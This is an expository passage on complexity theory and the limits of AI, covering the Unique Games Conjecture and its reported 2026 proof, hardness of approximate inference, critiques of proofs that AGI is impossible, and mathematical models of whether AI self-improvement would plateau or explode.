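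Dinur's *The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification* (2007) gave a new proof that shows where the gap comes from. The proof works in rounds that increase the smallest fraction of conditions that any setting leaves unsatisfied. In an instance with a million conditions and no solution, this fraction may be only one in a million. Each round at least doubles it, up to a fixed limit, while enlarging the instance by at most a constant factor. About 20 rounds are enough for a million conditions, and log₂ m rounds are enough for m conditions. If each round makes the instance C times larger, log₂ m rounds multiply its size by m to the power log₂ C, which is still polynomial. Ten years earlier, Håstad had built on the original version of the theorem to sharpen the gap to exactly what guessing achieves.

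### What the Unique Games Conjecture adds

Arora noted in a survey based on a 1998 lecture that the PCP theorem had led to limits on approximation for only some NP-hard problems. For others, a wide gap remained between the best known method and the best known limit.

One such problem is Max-Cut, the task of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between them. Assigning each point to a group by coin flip puts half the lines between the groups on average. In the mid-1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a much better method. It gives each point an arrow of length 1 in a space with many dimensions, and points the arrows so that joined points have arrows as far apart as possible. Computers can do this efficiently with semidefinite programming. The method then splits the space in two with a random cut through the centre and groups the points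 by which side their arrows fall on.

If two joined points have arrows at an angle θ, the split separates them with probability θ/π. Their line contributes (1 − cos θ)/2 to a total that is at least as large as the best possible cut. The probability is always at least 0.878 times that contribution, so the method has a ratio of 0.878 on average. Håstad had ruled out ratios above 16/17, or about 0.941, and nobody could prove whether any ratio between 0.878 and 0.941 was attainable.

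In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture about unique games that would, if true, settle many such questions. In a unique game, each variable takes one of k labels, and each condition links two variables so that every label of one fits exactly one label of the other. One example is a list of equations such as x − y = 3 on a clock with k hours. If all the conditions can hold together, an algorithm can easily find a solution by picking a label for one variable, using the conditions to work out the others, and starting again with a different label if they clash.

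Khot conjectured that the problem becomes extremely hard when a few violations are unavoidable. Specifically, he conjectured that for any small positive ε and δ, there is a number of labels k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish instances where some labelling satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the conditions from instances where no labelling satisfies more than a fraction δ. The International Mathematical Union described unique games as a remarkably simple problem that seems to capture why many other problems are hard even to approximate.

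In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra studied problems where the goal is to satisfy as many conditions as possible and each condition involves a fixed number of variables. He showed that, if the conjecture is true, a single method based on semidefinite programming achieves the best ratio possible in polynomial time for every such problem. Even a slight improvement on that ratio would then be NP-hard, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*.

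OpenAI published a proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026. An unreleased internal model wrote it, according to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the company's results in theoretical computer science. The proof is a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT to unique games. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes an accompanying version written for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The Lean version has 475 files, covers the full statement of the conjecture, and includes proofs of the PCP theorem and Håstad's theorem about equations. OpenAI also released proofs, which don't use the conjecture, of the exact limits for Max-Cut and vertex cover. Vertex cover is the problem of choosing as few points as possible so that every line in a network has a chosen end. A simple method achieves ratio 2 by going through the lines and choosing both ends whenever neither has been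 chosen.

Fei, Minzer and Wang had been working on a closely related question. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026), Dor Minzer of MIT heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on 11 September, and the three hurried to publish their own result. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) studies games in which a label at one end of a condition can fit four labels at the other. They proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish games where all the conditions can hold from games where only a tiny fraction can.

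One consequence concerns colouring a network so that joined points have different colours. Scheduling a school's exams so that no student has two at once is a problem of this kind. Even when three time slots would be enough, no polynomial-time method can always find a timetable with three slots, or even with 1,000, unless P = NP.

| Problem | Best known guarantee | Limit known before 2026, if P ≠ NP | Limit known now, if P ≠ NP |
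|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Cut | 0.878 | nothing above 0.941 | nothing above 0.878 |
| Vertex cover | 2 | nothing below 1.414 | nothing below 2 |
| Colouring a network that needs only 3 colours | a number of colours that grows with the network | not 5 colours | no fixed number of colours |

These theorems are some of the best support for the ceiling argument. People found the 0.878 method for Max-Cut in the 1990s, and unless P = NP, no superintelligence will find a polynomial-time method with a better worst-case guarantee, so by that measure people have already reached the limit on this problem.

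The proof suggests that research mathematics is different. Aaronson quotes a message in which Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, described part of its construction as "alien craziness". Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, recalls expecting in January that a proof would take another 10 to 20 years.

Even for unique games, NP-hardness is a weaker barrier than it sounds. In 2010 Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found a method that takes roughly 2 to the power nᶜ steps, where n is the number of variables and c is small if nearly all the conditions can hold. If c were 0.1, the exponential factor for an instance with 10 billion variables would be only 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The method doesn't contradict the new theorem, because the reduction from 3-SAT makes instances vastly larger. Their new size is a power of the original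 size, and Xie notes that the exponent grows like a tower of exponentials as the tolerated error shrinks.

### Approximate reasoning from evidence

An AI can hardly avoid drawing conclusions from incomplete evidence, though it might never need to colour a network. Walsh's warning that heuristics have fundamental limits is most worrying in such reasoning for anyone who relies on approximation.

Researchers often represent such reasoning with a Bayesian network, a diagram that links events and gives the probability of each one based on the events that directly influence it. In a medical network, which might connect diseases to symptoms, inference means calculating the probability of a disease given the observed symptoms. Exact inference is NP-hard, and in 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximate inference is too. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an estimate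 that is off by less than 1/2. Always answering 1/2, whatever the evidence, is never off by more than 1/2, so no fast method can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than that.

The proof turns a 3-SAT instance into a network in which each variable is a coin flip and a further event S happens if the flips satisfy every condition. If some fast method always estimates probabilities to within less than 1/2, we can use it to estimate the probability that the first variable, A, is true given S. If the estimate is at least 1/2, the true probability is above 0, so at least one solution has A true. If the estimate is below 1/2, the true probability is below 1, so at least one solution has A false. We then fix A at that value, add it to the evidence, and do the same for the next variable, B. After one estimate per variable, the fixed values form a solution if there is one.

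Some psychologists model the mind as carrying out Bayesian inference. When critics objected that this is intractable, the modellers often answered that brains only approximate it. In a 2011 article, *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure*, Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij replied that approximating these computations is intractable too. Their point, which also applies to computations inside an AI, was that calling a computation approximate does not make it feasible. They did not conclude that people can't reason under uncertainty.

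Walsh was right that for some problems, no fast method can guarantee a useful approximation on every instance. The general reply that a superintelligence can always approximate is therefore wrong if it means that such a method always exists.

### How often the bad instances arise

Håstad's theorem, the results on cliques and colouring, and Dagum and Luby's theorem are all worst-case results. Their proofs construct hard instances by encoding other hard problems, and these instances may look nothing like an ordinary timetable or diagnosis.

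Problems that are hard to approximate in the worst case can be much easier to approximate on average. In a network of n points where a coin flip decides whether to join each pair, the largest clique almost always has about 2 log₂ n points. A simple method starts with one point and keeps adding any point joined to all those chosen so far. It finds a clique of about log₂ n points, roughly half the maximum, although no fast method can guarantee anything close to that fraction for every network. But average-case problems can be hard too. In 1976 Richard Karp asked whether any fast method could find cliques noticeably larger than half the maximum in these random networks, and decades of work produced none.

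The weakness of average-case analysis is that it needs a probability distribution, and nobody knows the distribution of the problems an agent will meet. Real networks are not coin flips. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced a compromise in 2001, called smoothed analysis. An adversary picks the worst instance x it can find, and then small random errors change the numbers in it slightly. If T is the running time, g the random noise and σ its size, the smoothed running time is

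max over x of the average of T(x + σg).

A method does well on this measure if its slow instances are so finely tuned that slight noise usually spoils them.

Spielman and Teng used this to explain the success of the simplex method, which companies had relied on for decades to solve linear programming problems. A typical problem is to decide how much of each product to make for the highest profit, given limits on labour and materials. The possible plans form a solid with many flat faces, and the simplex method moves along its edges, from each corner to a better one. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed slightly squashed cubes in n dimensions on which a standard version of the method visits all 2ⁿ corners. With 50 dimensions, that is about a million billion corners. In practice, however, the method is usually fast. Spielman and Teng proved that, for a version of the simplex method,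 the smoothed number of steps is polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/σ.

This result is encouraging, but linear programming is not NP-hard, and other methods already solved it in polynomial time. René Beier and Berthold Vöcking studied a large class of optimisation problems that includes NP-hard ones. They showed that noise makes a problem in this class easy to solve exactly only if some method solves it quickly in the worst case whenever the numbers in the instance are small. Packing a bag meets this condition, but the general travelling salesman problem is NP-hard even when every distance is 1 or 2, so its difficulty does not come from finely tuned numbers.

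Restricting the inputs often helps more. For the travelling salesman problem, no guarantee is possible in general, but any desired accuracy is possible when the cities lie on a flat map. Gupta and colleagues list many cases in between. When distance means the number of lines along the shortest path through a network, their own method has a ratio of 89/64, or about 1.39. When every point also has the same number of lines, d, earlier methods have ratios that approach 1 as d grows. For MAX-3SAT, polynomial-time methods can get as close to the best score as one likes when an instance contains a sizeable fraction of all the conditions its variables could form.

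A solver can also measure how close its answer to one instance is to the best possible. For the travelling salesman problem, a calculation called the subtour relaxation quickly gives a length that no round trip can be shorter than. If that length is 10,000 kilometres and the solver has found a trip of 10,100, the trip is within about 1% of the shortest, whatever the worst-case theorems imply about other instances. Engineers have used such bounds in record-setting travelling-salesman computations.

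Bayesian inference becomes manageable under similar restrictions. In 1997 Dagum and Luby gave a fast randomised method for approximate inference in networks with a fixed number of observations and no probabilities extremely close to 0. Exact inference is also fast in networks that resemble trees. For example, a method that can process a network of 1,000 yes-or-no events in overlapping groups of at most 11 needs tables with about 2 million entries in total, even though the events have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations.

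Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij recommended that psychologists identify the restrictions that make a computation feasible and check whether those restrictions hold in the situations people face. People draw useful conclusions despite Dagum and Luby's theorem, so those situations presumably have some helpful structure. A machine could exploit the same structure, and the theorem has no bearing on whether it would do so better than people.

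## Proofs that human-level AI cannot be learned or computed

The hardness theorems discussed so far, including the results on approximation, concern tasks that an AI might face. Some researchers have tried to prove that building a humanlike mind is itself intractable, or that no computer could ever surpass people. A successful proof would provide a direct link between complexity theory and the abilities of machines, which the ceiling argument lacks.

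We can test each of these proofs by checking whether it also implies that the human brain could not exist or could not have evolved. Brains do exist and did evolve, so a proof that implies otherwise must contain a false assumption.

### The Ingenia theorem

The most prominent attempt at such a proof appears in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human intelligence. Ingenia plans to train a program on examples of human behaviour.

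They make the job much easier than it is for real engineers. The data contain no errors, Ingenia can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and some program that behaves like a person definitely exists. In their formal version, a situation s is a string of n bits and a behaviour is a shorter or longer string of some fixed length. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might display in situation s. Ingenia draws random pairs of situations and behaviours from a probability distribution D, and has to find a program A, no longer than K bits, for which

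Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the probability that a behaviour picked at random would be humanlike. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some constant d. Suppose ten of 1,000 possible behaviours are humanlike, so a random choice succeeds 1% of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², Ingenia's program needs to succeed only 1.01% of the time. The learning method doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt, as long as its probability of finding one doesn't shrink too fast either.

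Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. They prove that it is intractable by a reduction from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection with minds. An instance of Perfect-vs-Chance consists of a size limit k and a source of random pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. One of two things is true:

- some fast program of at most k bits always predicts y correctly from x; or
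- no program of at most k bits predicts y correctly with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n¹⁻ᶜ), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

With n = 100 and c = 1/2, the second possibility means that no short program is right more than about 50.1% of the time. It sounds easy to tell such different cases apart, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is NP-hard, in a sense that allows randomised reductions. The rest of the proof goes as follows:

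1. Suppose that some fast learning method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the right behaviour, and run the learning method on these pairs with K = k. There are only two possible behaviours, so blind choice succeeds half the time.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh pairs. Repeat the training and testing many times, and keep the most accurate program. If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the probability that 100,000 runs all fail is below 1 in 20,000.
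4. If a perfect program exists, the best program found will almost certainly be clearly better than chance. If no short program does appreciably better than chance, the best one found won't either.
5. Its accuracy therefore reveals which case holds, and the learning method has provided a fast randomised way to solve an NP-hard problem.

Hardly any theorists believe that such a way exists. The result, which van Rooij and colleagues call the Ingenia theorem, is therefore a conditional lower bound, like most in complexity theory.

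They draw very strong conclusions from the theorem. Any AI built in the next few decades, they write, will be a "decoy" that may look like a mind but will be wrong in exponentially many situations. Building a mind one ability at a time wouldn't help, because a fast way to build and join the parts would be a fast way to build the whole. They also use the theorem to argue against the claim that AGI is inevitable, since nobody can promise that a search will succeed unless they have a feasible way to carry it out.

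### Arbitrary data and human data

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto found a gap in the argument where the learning method receives the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof applies the method to data from any source that a fast program can imitate. A method could work on human behaviour and fail on these other data, and it would then be no use for solving Perfect-vs-Chance. Van Rooij and colleagues use the letter D for both the human distribution and the arbitrary one, which makes the switch easy to miss.

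If the method has to work on every such source, the proof is valid, but its conclusion is much less surprising. Theorists have known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute but hard to learn from examples. For instance, cryptographers design hash functions to scramble their input so thoroughly that the output looks random.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out tasks that machines can learn. Every step stays the same if we replace "human behaviour" with "correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of pictures, yet neural networks learned to label those photographs well in 2012. The proof would even apply to the trivial task of learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

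The mistake is like calling a particular 3-SAT instance hard because 3-SAT is NP-complete. Human behaviour is a single instance of the learning problem, and a trivial method would solve it, as with any single instance. The method would ignore the data and print the program A that van Rooij and colleagues assume exists. The problem in the theorem is hard because one method must work for every distribution.

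The theorem doesn't rule out brains, since it concerns the search for a program and allows the program itself to run quickly. It doesn't directly cover evolution either, because evolution selected animals that left more offspring and never trained on samples of human behaviour. Children are a better test because they learn to behave much like the people around them, partly from examples, and van Rooij and colleagues intend their conclusion to hold for any learning method. If learning human behaviour were intractable for every learner, children couldn't do it. They succeed because they are born with brains suited to learning human language and customs. Those brains would be very bad at predicting a hash function, which contradicts the assumption that whatever can learn human behaviour can learn everything else too.

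Machine learning researchers call such built-in tendencies inductive biases. Convolutional networks, for example, look for the same small patterns all over an image, which suits photographs because an object can appear anywhere in them. Nobody has proved that engineers can't find the right biases for a humanlike mind, though Guerzhoy acknowledges that they might never find them.

The theorem does restrict the data somewhat, because a fast program must be able to produce them, but it still allows hash functions and strings of gibberish that no person would write. The restriction could be offered as a defence of the theorem, and according to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has presented it as important.

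Another defence would be to find some part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable. People can carry out algorithms that scramble information by hand. For example, someone who encrypts messages with a one-time pad, a secret random key used only once, produces text that no learner can predict. But this isn't an interesting limit on AI, and no other person could predict the text either. For less extreme examples, the training data may include people's intermediate working, or even a program for the algorithm, which would make learning much easier. A real proof would also need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has.

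Because the theorem sets a low standard for success, real systems can be compared with that standard. Van Rooij and colleagues assert that existing AIs fail to meet it. But writing is a human behaviour, and a language model choosing the next word from tens of thousands of possibilities often picks the one a human author used, which a blind guess would almost never do. One could reply that the theorem is asymptotic, but then it doesn't tell us what is feasible for situations of the size people deal with.

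Even a corrected theorem would mostly limit how well AI can imitate people. B_s contains what people might do, so a chess program would get no credit for a brilliant move that no person would consider. A superintelligence would have to outperform people, which is a different goal from behaving like them. Developers also train AI systems directly on results, such as winning a game or producing a proof that passes a checker.

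*Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published Guerzhoy's reply in 2026. That year, van Rooij and Guest repeated their conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, writing that the sun would die out before machine learning produced AGI. They did not answer the objection about arbitrary data. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and the theorem leaves open whether human behaviour has enough structure for a machine to learn all of it.

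### Minds beyond ordinary computation

In 2012 the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann used undecidability to argue against superintelligence. Theorists arrange undecidable problems in levels. The halting problem belongs to the lowest level, because anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does. The question of whether a program runs forever on at least one input is one level higher. Running the program can't confirm this, because it might still stop, however long it has run.

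Wiedermann modelled minds as systems that keep changing as they interact with the world, in ways that a fixed program may not be able to reproduce, so they can be more powerful than ordinary computers. He argued that human-level intelligence reaches at most the second level of the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks undecidable problems by difficulty, and he defined superintelligence as anything above human level. Since even exponential growth in computing power doesn't make undecidable problems solvable, he concluded that it would not lead to superintelligence.

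This argument allows for the existence of brains only by supposing that they may have powers that known physics seems to forbid. Fox (2024) gives the usual reasoning in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. As far as anyone knows, everything obeys quantum mechanics. A quantum computer could simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer could simulate the quantum computer, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. So no physical object can compute a function that an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory could not. This claim about nature, called the physical Church–Turing thesis, is well supported but has no mathematical proof.

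If the thesis is true, brains and machines face the same limit on what they can compute, so Wiedermann's levels don't separate them. As Yampolskiy pointed out, a system can also be superintelligent without solving undecidable problems, much as a chess grandmaster can beat a beginner without using a more powerful model of computation. And if interacting with the world did let people compute more than ordinary computers can, Wiedermann would still have to explain why a machine interacting with the same world couldn't benefit too.

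Other writers pass the brain test by treating the brain as an exception, though their positions don't follow from complexity theory. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that people can see the truth of mathematical statements that no computer could prove, because of undiscovered physics in the brain. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue mainly from physics and unpredictability, deny that the brain is a machine of any kind.

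Undecidability gives firmer results about recognising general intelligence than about building it. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines AGI relative to a particular mix of tasks and a limited budget of time, memory and data. Majumdar argues that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every agent, whether it meets such a definition, and that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can make an agent that met the definition fail it. But Majumdar also writes that people do not satisfy any formal notion of generality, so these results can't show that machines will remain less capable than people. Human brains evolved without anyone certifying them as intelligent. Engineers can similarly test a particular system on the tasks they care about, though they can't get a guarantee that covers every task.

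### A fixed amount of computation per word

Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka made a narrower claim in 2025 about transformers, the neural networks behind most language models. A transformer writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a prompt of N tokens, it takes on the order of N² steps to produce the next one, however difficult the question is. The time hierarchy theorem, a result from the 1960s, implies that a computer can solve some problems in about N³ steps but not in N². Sikka and Sikka concluded that language models, and agents built from them, will inevitably make errors on tasks above a certain complexity.

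The argument is right about a single token. No system can reliably do a computation that needs a billion steps if it has to stop after a million. The same is true of the brain. Anyone who had to multiply two ten-digit numbers within a second would almost certainly get the answer wrong. People get around this by taking longer and writing down intermediate results.

Language models can do so too. Each token a model writes becomes part of its input, so it can store an intermediate result and continue. Suppose a task needs N³ steps for a prompt of N tokens. Ignoring constant factors, a 1,000-token prompt then requires a billion steps. The model performs about a million steps per token, so about a thousand tokens of working would provide enough raw computation. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that, in their mathematical model, transformers that can write a polynomial number of intermediate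 tokens can solve exactly the problems in P.

Sikka and Sikka did consider models that reason in writing, but argued that each step of the reasoning has the same limit as before and that models can't write nearly enough tokens for many complex tasks. The limit on each step matters little if the model can split the work into small steps, as every ordinary computer does. The limit on total length is real, but people have it too, since neither a person nor a language model can write out 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

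A model with access to tools needs to write even less. Sikka and Sikka give the example of multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ steps by the method taught at school. A model can write a few lines of code for this, and an ordinary computer can then multiply two matrices with a million entries each in about a second. The example is also weaker than it looks, because a prompt that includes both matrices contains 2n² numbers. N is then at least 2n², so even N² steps are more than n³.

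A model may still reason incorrectly, for example by making a mistake in a long chain of steps or writing faulty code. But those are errors in carrying out a method, and knowing the limit on the computation behind each token doesn't let us predict how common they will remain.

### Evolution's luck and evolution's budget

Human brains prove that matter can be arranged to produce human-level intelligence. They are weaker evidence that engineers can find such an arrangement, because evolution may have had advantages that engineers lack.

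Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, considers what would follow if producing creatures with human-level language were intractable unless P = NP. Since such creatures arose on Earth through a physical process, Guerzhoy concludes that either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened, and would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP than believe in such a coincidence. A less drastic response is to reject the assumption that the problem is intractable. Intractability also describes how the required computation grows with the size of the problem, whereas evolution had to produce only creatures of a certain size. It might have done so with an enormous but finite amount of computation.

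The computation required could still be far beyond human means. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of evolving nervous systems in a single year would take a computer that performs between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. Even at the low end, a million chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about ten billion years to run the simulation. Bostrom considered this a poor guide to how much computation designing AI would take, because evolution was not directed at intelligence and engineers can skip much of the process.

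A large number of trials also can't explain evolution's success if the search was truly exponential. Peter Crockford and colleagues estimated in 2023 that at most about 10⁴⁰ cells have ever lived on Earth. If each cell had tried one random sequence of DNA, together they could have been expected to find a specific sequence of only about 66 letters. A typical human gene uses more than a thousand letters to encode its protein. Evolution got much further than blind search could because many small changes were useful on their own, and natural selection kept them. So unless we were extraordinarily lucky, the search for a brain had structure that a fairly simple process could exploit.

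*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, defends the possibility that we were that lucky. It treats designing AGI as a search for a program that scores highly on a variant of Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, and conjectures that the search gets exponentially harder as the program gets longer. One reason is that AGI would be a "magic wand" that people could use on every other problem, and complexity theory often suggests that methods this powerful don't exist or are too slow. Another is that a standard idealised way of learning from evidence, by testing every possible program, takes exponential time even when each program can run only briefly.

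On this view, evolution had a minuscule chance of producing human-level intelligence on any one planet. In an infinite universe it would still succeed somewhere, and only the beings it produced there could ask how it happened. The post suggests that the human mind combines an "easy" part, which natural selection could improve gradually, with a "hard" part that appeared by luck some time after our ancestors' brains had reached roughly the level of a chimpanzee's. Evolution could then have improved the easy part quickly and produced modern humans.

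We can't dismiss this explanation by pointing out that we exist, because we would observe that either way. But there is little positive evidence for it. According to the post, the timing of human evolution is consistent with one very lucky step, but we might see the same timing if no such step was needed. Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that animals as distantly related as crows and octopuses evolved sophisticated problem-solving separately, so at least that much intelligence probably didn't require a fluke. As far as we know, only the last stretch, from apes to people, happened just once.

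Commenters objected that a problem whose difficulty grows exponentially can still be manageable at the size that matters, and the post's author agreed that human-level AI might be feasible even if the conjecture is true. Since then, AI systems have learned to converse, write software and prove research-level theorems, although nobody has reverse-engineered the brain. This progress doesn't refute a conjecture about the whole of human intelligence, but it leaves fewer and fewer human abilities that could depend on the supposedly hard part.

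The post doesn't support the ceiling argument even if evolution was lucky. Engineers could study the brain, copy the hard part and redesign the easy part, which the author thought could probably be improved a lot. The author expected a huge government project of this kind to produce superhuman intelligence, and considered preparing for it a high priority.

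## Models of self-improvement when each step gets harder

Even if engineers built a humanlike mind, each further improvement might be harder than the last. An AI that designed its own successors would then gain less from each one, and the intelligence explosion that Good predicted could slow to a stop.

### Naam's arithmetic

Naam made this argument in 2014, in two guest posts on the blog of the science fiction writer Charles Stross, using an analogy with computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, but chemists still can't simulate most molecules exactly, because the computation required rises so steeply with the number of electrons. Even the fastest and least accurate approximate methods take about N² steps for a system of size N. Naam suggested that designing a mind of intelligence N might also take N² units of work.

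Suppose a team with a combined intelligence of 1 builds an AI with an intelligence of 2. Suppose also that a designer's intelligence equals the units of work it can do, and that designing an AI of intelligence N takes N² units. The AI can do 2 units, so the best successor it can design has an intelligence of √2, or about 1.41, which is only about 70% of its own.

This calculation has a flaw. By the same rule, the team could do only 1 unit of work, yet it designed an AI that takes 4. Naam later revised the post to give gains of 40% and then 19%, which are roughly the figures we get if we credit the team with the 4 units it must have done. An AI twice as intelligent can then do 8 units, enough to design a successor of intelligence √8, or about 2.83. Continuing in this way gives a convergent series:

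| | Intelligence (team = 1) | Gain over its designer |
|---|---|---|
| First AI | 2 | 100% |
| Second AI | 2.83 | 41% |
| Third AI | 3.36 | 19% |
| Fourth AI | 3.67 | 9% |
| Fifth AI | 3.83 | 4% |
| Limit | 4 | 0% |

An AI of intelligence 4 could do 16 units of work, exactly enough to design another AI like itself.

Naam's follow-up post presented a spreadsheet of growth curves by a reader, Paul Baumbart. Baumbart defined intelligence as the ability to do AI research, assumed that a designer at level 1 can create a mind at level 2, and varied how steeply the difficulty rises, from linear to exponential. Intelligence levelled off on almost every curve except the linear one. The curves left out any new hardware the AI might acquire. Walsh used a similar series in 2016 to show that a system could keep improving itself forever without exceeding twice its original intelligence.

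### A plateau can be far above people

Gwern objects that an AI could copy itself, so it would never have to accept a successor only 70% as intelligent. This refutes the original figure but not the series that levels off at 4.

Gwern's second objection is that the model holds resources fixed. In the quadratic model, an AI of intelligence 2 with twice the team's computing power could do 16 units of work and design a successor of intelligence 4. With four times the team's computing power, that successor could do 64 units and reach 8. Intelligence can therefore keep doubling as long as computing power doubles too. Whether computing power could keep doubling depends on money, factories and electricity, which are outside the scope of complexity theory.

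Even with fixed resources, a process that levels off may do so far above human level. The plateau in the table is four times the intelligence of the whole team that built the first AI, and Naam was explicit that the comparison is with the team and not with a single person. If the first AI were ten times as intelligent as the team, the same rule would give

10, 31.6, 56.2, 75.0, 86.6, …

with a limit of 100. In general the limit is the square of the first AI's intelligence, so an AI only 10% better than its makers would never lead to one more than 21% better. Nobody can deduce from the N² rule which of these cases is realistic. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, an early reply to Naam, compared the question to the Drake equation for the number of alien civilisations, which multiplies several quantities that nobody knows precisely.

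Gwern adds that the people who proposed an intelligence explosion never required it to continue forever. Good's own cost estimates seem to allow for diminishing returns. Animals show that large effects are possible despite diminishing returns. A mouse has 284 times as many neurons as a fly, a cat about 11 times as many as a mouse, and a person 113 times as many as a cat. Neuron counts are a crude measure, and it's hard to argue that a cat is 11 times better than a mouse at anything. But the difference between a cat and a person was enough for humans to take over the planet.

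The levelling off also depends on an assumption that is easy to miss. In Naam's model, every AI designs its successor from scratch. Suppose instead that it starts from its own design and does only the extra work, so that going from N to a higher level M takes M² − N² units. The difficulty is still quadratic, but the series becomes

2, 3.46, 5.08, 6.80, 8.57, …

and has no limit. Each AI adds a little less than 2 to the level before.

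The argument for an intelligence explosion needs what the philosopher David Chalmers, in 2010, called a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Diminishing returns would make the thesis false. Chalmers thought it was plausible anyway, because fairly small differences between designers can have huge effects. For example, Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while the average person invents nothing comparable. Chalmers also noted that a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have some of the same consequences as an explosion.

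Yampolskiy was more pessimistic in the 2015 paper where he attributed future progress on hard problems to better hardware. Because computation has limits, he expected self-improving systems with different initial designs to converge on nearly the same design. This is a reason to expect self-improvement to plateau eventually, but we can't infer from it how capable the systems would be at that point.

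### Research effort and harder ideas

Economists have a better model of progress that gets harder, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI. Let A be the quality of AI software, for example the amount of useful work it can do with a given computer, and let E be the amount of research effort. Then, leaving out a constant,

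dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β).

The left side is the speed at which A increases. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, E^λ / A^β, so with a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as A rises.

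Most industries seem to work like this. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Naam offered the chip maker Intel as evidence against a runaway, since it used tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processors to design better processors, yet each doubling took roughly the same time. The equation explains this, since people did much of the work and their number doesn't double when chips get twice as good.

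If AI did all the research, however, E would rise with A. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and everything depends on the returns parameter,

r = λ/β.

If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster than the workforce grows, and growth slows. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before. The following table sets β at 1 and assumes the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for gains in training efficiency.

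| Returns parameter | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Ninth doubling | Time for all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.7 | 5.5 months | 10 months | 24 months | 9 years |
| r = 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
| r = 1.4 | 3.4 months | 1.5 months | 2 weeks | 17 months |

Nine doublings improve A about 500-fold, so even with r = 0.7, AI software would become about 500 times better in nine years. Naam's quadratic rule, with each design building on the last, corresponds to r = 0.5. In this model, diminishing returns this severe rule out an explosion, but they never stop improvement by themselves.

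The automated workforce could also be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on research that would take a person a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models. Naam, by contrast, expected the first AI smarter than a person to be no match for the tens of thousands of minds that had built it.

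### Growth that would reach infinity

When r is above 1, the equation makes A infinite after a finite time, which nobody expects to happen. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the infinity to the assumption that improvement is continuous. In reality, an AI has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls this delay the generation time.

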